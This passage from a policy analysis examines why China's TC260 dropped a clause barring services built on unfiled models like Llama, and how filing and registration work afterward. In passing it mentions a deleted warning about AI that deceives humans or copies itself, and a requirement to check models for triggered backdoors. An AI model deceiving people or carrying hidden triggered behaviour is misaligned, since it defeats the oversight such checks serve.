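Patrick Zhang wrote in Geopolitechs that regulators realised the problem and dropped the restriction after the industry and experts questioned it. The May draft also loosened another rule, which fits this account. In February TC260 had required providers to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered illegal content, or tried to induce it, three times in a row or five times in a day. The May draft lets providers set these thresholds themselves, as long as they announce the policy to users.

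But Zhang cites no document for this. Zhang had evidently seen some official account of the draft, because the article quotes the committee on its purpose and timetable. None of the quotes are about clause 6(a). An official reason would normally appear in the drafting notes or in the table where a committee records its response to each comment (意见汇总处理表), but no such explanation is publicly known. In the quoted passage, the committee claims "a good consensus among various regulators and companies" on the February document. Committees often praise their own work this way, so the remark is only weak evidence against Zhang's account.

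The rule was already gone when the public consultation on the national standard opened on 23 May, so any objections that influenced its removal must have reached TC260 earlier, through comments on the October draft, the closed sessions before the February document, or later contacts with the drafters. SESEC reports that TC260's secretariat briefed companies on the draft national standard and its most significant changes on 28 April, and that the version published in May contained no major changes. If SESEC means changes since the briefing, the committee had probably dropped the rule by 28 April, less than eight weeks after releasing the February document. But SESEC may be comparing the May draft with the February document, in which case it did not regard the deletion as major.

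The drafters had at least one more chance to change the text. According to Geopolitechs, a TC260 working group discussed the draft on 11 May and agreed to publish it, and the drafters made their last changes in response to feedback received by 14 May.

The list of drafters does little more to explain why the rule was removed. The May draft leaves it blank. Compared with the February list, the 2025 standard adds DeepSeek and 01.AI, the start-up that had used Llama's architecture, and drops Baichuan, SenseTime and Zhipu, which all had their own models to offer. These changes may have made the group friendlier to companies building on other people's models. However, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and iFlytek stayed, and the 2025 list dates from almost a year after the deletion.

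### Confusion over the clause

Bit Wise writes that the clause "had caused confusion" because lawyers disagreed over whether enough fine-tuning could make a foreign model acceptable. It then reports the clause's deletion but does not claim that the confusion caused it.

If the clause was confusing, that was a better reason to rewrite it than to delete it. TC260 had already reworded it once, in February, and could have defined "third party" or explained how much fine-tuning makes a new model. Either addition would have forced the committee to decide openly whether start-ups could build public services on Llama. Deleting the clause avoided that decision, which may have appealed to the drafters, but there is no evidence that they thought about it this way.

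### The rules for writing standards

The move from a technical document to a national standard may itself have led to the deletion. The preface to the May draft says that the draft follows GB/T 1.1-2020, the national standard on how to write standards, but the preface to the February document has no such statement.

*Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard* (Chen and Liu, 2024) quotes provisions of GB/T 1.1-2020. Clause 5.5.3 bars drafters from including legal requirements such as administrative measures, legal liability and penalties. Another clause bars them from citing laws, regulations or policy documents as binding references, and from including general instructions to obey the law. Drafters may still mention a legal duty as information if they present it as a constraint from outside the standard.

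Clause 6(a) fits these provisions badly. Chen and Liu write that a standard should contain technical requirements, such as those for a product's specifications, performance, design and testing. A model's filing status is not a technical property, because a model can go from unfiled to filed without any change to its parameters.

Several other deletions follow the same pattern. TC260's February text mentioned filing in three places: the instruction to submit an assessment report when filing, clause 6(a), and a requirement that the report meet the filing rules. The May draft omits all three. The drafters also cut the statement that the text supports the Interim Measures, a general instruction to do other safety work in line with Chinese law, and a ban on training with information that Chinese law and policy require companies to block. They removed the requirement that three responsible people,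 including the company's legal representative, sign the report. Most of these passages have nothing to do with foundation models, but someone checking the February text against GB/T 1.1-2020 would have had reason to remove nearly all of them.

This explanation has the best textual support, though Chen and Liu do not discuss the generative AI standard and no known statement from the committee confirms it. The drafters applied the rules unevenly. Both the May draft and the 2025 standard require labels on generated images and video to meet "relevant national regulations", which closely resembles the wording that GB/T 1.1-2020 tells drafters to avoid. The drafters also cut a warning about long-term risks, such as AI that deceives humans or copies itself, and the provisions that Chen and Liu quote do not explain that cut. A defender of clause 6(a) could also have argued that it created no administrative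 measure, because the Interim Measures had already established filing.

The drafting rules also don't explain why regulators would give up the policy itself. GB/T 1.1-2020 limits what goes into a standard, but the CAC could have put the same sentence in its own notice. The texts show that the clause was deleted, but not why. The most likely explanation is that the new format gave the drafters a reason to cut every requirement tied to filing, and that few people would have fought to keep a clause that companies reportedly disliked and lawyers read in different ways.

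### What filing still requires

The deletion removed a written reason for rejecting a service built on Llama, but it did not entitle any company to approval. Zhang therefore went too far in concluding, in Geopolitechs in May 2024, that providers were now "free to use open-source models like Llama 3" and to offer services based on fine-tuned versions.

The duty to file comes from Article 17 of the Interim Measures, so TC260 cannot waive it by changing a standard. The duty applies whatever model the service uses. Bit Wise describes compliance with the draft standard as necessary but not sufficient for approval, because officials still run their own tests.

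GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, so it is not binding by itself. Chen and Liu explain that a recommended standard becomes compulsory when a law or regulation cites it, as a 2007 regulation on information security did with several standards. The Interim Measures predate GB/T 45654-2025 by almost two years and do not cite it. The standard has practical force because of its role in filing. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models rapidly.

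The requirements on training data could still cause trouble for a start-up that uses Llama, because the Standardization Administration of China again counts pre-training data as training data. Under Appendix B, assessors also check at least a tenth of the provider's records on the safety of its data sources, from both before and after collection. A start-up has no such records for the data Meta used to train Llama.

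But a start-up that downloads a Chinese open-weight model usually lacks the developer's records too. Requiring complete records from everyone would block much of the fine-tuning that small companies do. Officials presumably accept less in practice, possibly proof that the base model is on file. A filed model would then still have an advantage that the standard does not mention. No known official document confirms such a practice.

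Other requirements apply equally to filed and unfiled models:

- Providers must regularly check their models for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input can trigger. If they find one, they must deal with it, for example by fine-tuning the model or making it "unlearn" the behaviour.
- The question banks for testing should cover every language that the service supports. A chatbot that answers in both Chinese and English therefore needs tests in both.
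- A provider that runs a model on users' own devices must include a security module that screens the output and keeps logs, and must update its keyword list when the device is online.

The check for backdoors partly addresses a concern behind the old rule, that a downstream company may inherit a fault from the model's developer. The provider tests the model itself, so it can check Llama as well as Qwen. But it can easily miss a trigger that it doesn't know to look for.

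Disclosure rules still put little pressure on companies that use foreign models. As in February, a provider "should" (宜) publicly disclose its use of foundation models, and Appendix B makes this optional in the assessment. The standard does not specify whether the compulsory summary for users must name the original model when the provider has modified it.

### Registration for services that use a filed model

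A company can avoid part of this work by building on a filed model without changing it. According to the Guangzhou guide, public services that directly call a filed model through an API "or other means" go through registration (登记) instead of filing, even if they could influence public opinion. Registration does not require a security assessment report.

For registration, the guide still asks for the other documents that filing requires, along with test accounts. It describes the steps for filing and registration together, including the provincial and national reviews, so an applicant cannot tell from the guide which checks registration skips. Once approved, a registered service receives a "launch number" (上线编号) rather than a filing number.

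Whether a company can register instead of filing depends on the word "directly". An app that sends questions to Baidu's servers clearly qualifies for registration if the model it uses is on file. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs an unmodified copy on its own servers may also qualify under "other means", but only if officials treat the copy as the filed model. They may not, because the developer may have filed a different version from the one it released for download. A company that fine-tunes a model appears not to qualify, since AppInChina lists fine-tuned models among those that need their own filing.

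The table sets out the main cases for public services that fall under Article 17.

| Model behind the service | Procedure in 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A filed model, called directly | Registration | The provider depends on the developer to correct faults in the model |
| A fine-tuned version of a filed model | Filing | The provider must do its own assessment and may lack the original data records |
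| Llama or another unfiled model, with or without fine-tuning | Filing | No clause in the standard forbids it, but the provider cannot point to an existing filing and may lack the original data records |
| The provider's own new model | Filing | The provider must document all of its training data |

Registration gives companies an incentive to use a filed model, which clause 6(a) would have required. That incentive may be enough to persuade a small company that needs only a general chatbot. A company with a good reason to use an unfiled model can still apply, but it must go through a full assessment and the result is less certain.

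The market has grown rapidly despite the filing requirement. MLex reported 748 filed services by the end of 2025, almost four times the CAC's total from August 2024. These figures do not show which base models the services use. No filing for a service on a foreign model is publicly known, which may be because companies prefer Chinese models or because officials informally discourage foreign ones.

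### What is at stake now that Chinese open models lead

Chinese start-ups need Llama much less than they did when TC260 wrote the rule. By 2026 Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Llama in downloads, and a company that wants a free, capable base model can choose a Chinese one. If regulators restored the February 2024 rule today, most start-ups could comply far more easily than in 2024.

The rule would still hurt some companies. A multinational that uses one foreign model for its assistant in every country would need a separate Chinese version, and the best model for a specialised product might be foreign. Start-ups using Chinese models could also suffer, because clause 6(a) covered every unfiled third-party model. They could develop products on a new Chinese open-weight model as soon as it was released, but could not launch them until someone had filed the model. New models appear so often that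 this delay could now matter to more Chinese companies than the loss of Llama.
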